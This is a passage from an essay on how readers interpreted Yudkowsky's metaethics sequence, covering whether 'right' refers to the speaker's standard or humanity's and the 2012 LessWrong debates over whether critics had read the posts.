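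Yudkowsky's talk of a fixed framework suggests that the AI should keep the old values. That answer protects people from the Dark Lords, but it makes a lot depend on which day somebody switches the AI on.

### The speaker's standard or humanity's

Anyone who thinks the pill makes murder right on Yudkowsky's theory has misread him. But the posts support both answers about KillerRichard, so readers who disagree about that case may both have read him carefully.

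In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky says of the rightness function that "only upon me is it written", and later recalls realizing that "there was no foundation but humanity". He builds the function partly from the arguments that would sway him, then tells his reader that it "happens to be the same thing that labels things right in your own brain". The word "happens" makes this a psychological claim, which could be false of some readers.

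The conversation between Bob and Sally in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* suggests that they are appealing to a standard shared by humanity. Sally asks Bob whether most humans ought to be persuadable that abortion is wrong, and later says she doesn't think she is a psychopath by common human standards. If each had just a private standard, they would need to compare only those two standards.

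Two days later, in *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics*, Yudkowsky had Bob and Sally argue about "Enamuh", which is "humane" spelled backward. He allowed that they might mean different things by it, and labeled these Enamuh_Bob and Enamuh_Sally, which attaches a standard to each person. In that case, he said, both would be making an error by using the same name. But they could ignore the difference if it appeared only in the sixth decimal place and didn't affect which wire to cut on a bomb.

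The example of the psychopath who wants the whole pie is consistent with either a human standard or the speaker's own. Yudkowsky says that fairness is still a third each, but he is the speaker, and a third each would be fair by either standard.

Ord noticed the problem at the time. He had thought that only the judge's mental machinery counted, but steven's formula required the judge and the person judged to share it. He asked about a psychopathic murderer who will never accept that he shouldn't kill. People who know that the murderer doesn't share their moral framework can still judge that he shouldn't kill, but on steven's formula they would be asserting that he does share it.

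Yudkowsky had also told Ord that moral argument wasn't guaranteed to lead to "a unique value system or even a unique transpersonal value system". These passages fit best with the reading that each speaker has their own standard and that Yudkowsky was betting human speakers' standards nearly coincide. If they do, it hardly matters which reading is correct, and nearly all his examples come from cases where they probably do. He never says clearly what "right" refers to if they don't.

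Later readers often filled the gap without saying so. A commenter on *An Attempt in Layman's Language to Explain the Metaethics* used a function V that takes a group and a thing to evaluate. V(Pebblesorters, _) is primality, V(Elves, _) is Christmas spirit, and V(Humans, _) is morality. This is currying again, but the commenter filled in a whole species, whereas Yudkowsky got Sexiness_20934 by filling in one man, Fred.

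Readers of *Seq Rerun The Bedrock of Morality Arbitrary*, a thread for rereading Yudkowsky's post, argued about how he would compare us with the pebblesorters. One thought he would call their morality inferior by the human standard. Another thought he would reject that description if it put the two species on an equal footing, and would say that human morality is simply right. They really disagreed about how to use the word, but both assumed there is one human morality, so their argument couldn't help Ann and Ben.

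### Had the critics read enough?

Defenders had a simpler explanation for the misreadings. They thought the critics hadn't done the reading. They argued this at length in 2012, after Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out his doubts about Yudkowsky's organization in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Yudkowsky had described metaethics as a solved problem, and one commenter on Karnofsky's post called the claim megalomaniac.

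This critic admitted to not having read the sequence, but had struggled through *The Meaning of Right*, which they put at more than 7,000 words, and skimmed many other essays. From these they took the theory to be that we find out what is right by asking what our brains would say if we were fully informed, and that all brains compute the same hardwired function. They saw no reason to obey that function, and argued that a person could decide the brain's built-in moral responses were despicable leftovers from evolution and override them.

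Someone asked what the critic would use to override them, "your spleen?" The critic answered that another part of the brain would do.

Reading *Morality as Fixed Computation*, a much shorter post, would have helped the critic with one of these points, because Yudkowsky rejects a summary by Ord there that is close to "what we would say if fully informed." Yudkowsky answers the complaint about obeying our brains in the essay the critic did read, where he says there is no general principle to trust our moral intuitions and that we can reject one intuition on the basis of others. The complaint that people's brains may not all compute the same function isn't a misreading, since the posts don't settle that question.

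One defender replied that the critic's version of Yudkowsky's position was "only somewhat related" to the real one, and that Yudkowsky had already answered the relevant objections, but didn't say how. The critic complained that people in a normal forum would supply the arguments a critic had missed, and asked whether Yudkowsky had read even one book by each of the philosophers he dismissed. Another participant thought this question was strange coming from someone who defended criticizing posts without reading them.

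A third defender had read all of Yudkowsky's Sequences and believed that most people on the site had too. Someone cited the 2011 survey, in which only 23% said they had read almost all of them and 54% said they had read more than half. The defender admitted the mistake.

One defender argued that Yudkowsky had needed a whole sequence because unprepared readers immediately fall into standard confusions about objective morality, but added that even half the people who do read it come away thinking it is relativism "or something". That figure was a guess, but if it is anywhere near right, skipping the posts can't be the main cause of the misreadings. One reader in 2012 had read the sequence twice and still had to ask for a summary.

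Defenders who had read it didn't agree on what it showed, either. One told the critic that Yudkowsky's answer was to check what your brain says you should do, "and that's all there is to it". This is close to the misreading that something is right because I currently think it is, and the critic reasonably cited the defender's comment as support.

The argument also came up in 2012 under *Our Phyg Is Not Exclusive Enough*, a post about how much LessWrong should expect its members to have read. ("Phyg" is "cult" with each letter moved thirteen places along the alphabet.) One defender called the sequence a bit of a mess but took a simple lesson from it: do the right thing, where "right" is an incredibly complex set of preferences found only in human brains, and don't worry that it isn't "objective". The defender blamed most disagreement on people who hadn't read and understood the posts. But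 Yudkowsky had told Roko that his own metaethics was objective.

Others in the discussion were less satisfied. One found the sequence "grossly incomplete" and wanted a fuller account of what Yudkowsky meant by "should" and how to combine different people's preferences. Another asked whether anyone had shown that readers agreed on the point he was making. A third said that nobody on LessWrong seemed able to understand it, and someone replied, "Nah. Subjectivism."

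The disagreement was clearest between two readers who knew the posts well. One said they used "blonde" differently from almost everyone else, probably because of unusual color perception. Whether a woman is blonde is an objective fact in this reader's language and in their friends' language, but the two facts can differ. The reader thought "good" worked the same way in Yudkowsky's theory. The other, citing steven's formula and Yudkowsky's agreement with it, replied that everyone's moral words have a single meaning, which we would discover if we followed the arguments far enough.

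The first reader doubted this because of a long-standing quarrel with friends over anger. The reader thought getting angry was deeply blameworthy, while many of the friends thought it blameworthy not to get angry at something outrageous. As far as the reader could tell, no further argument would settle the quarrel.
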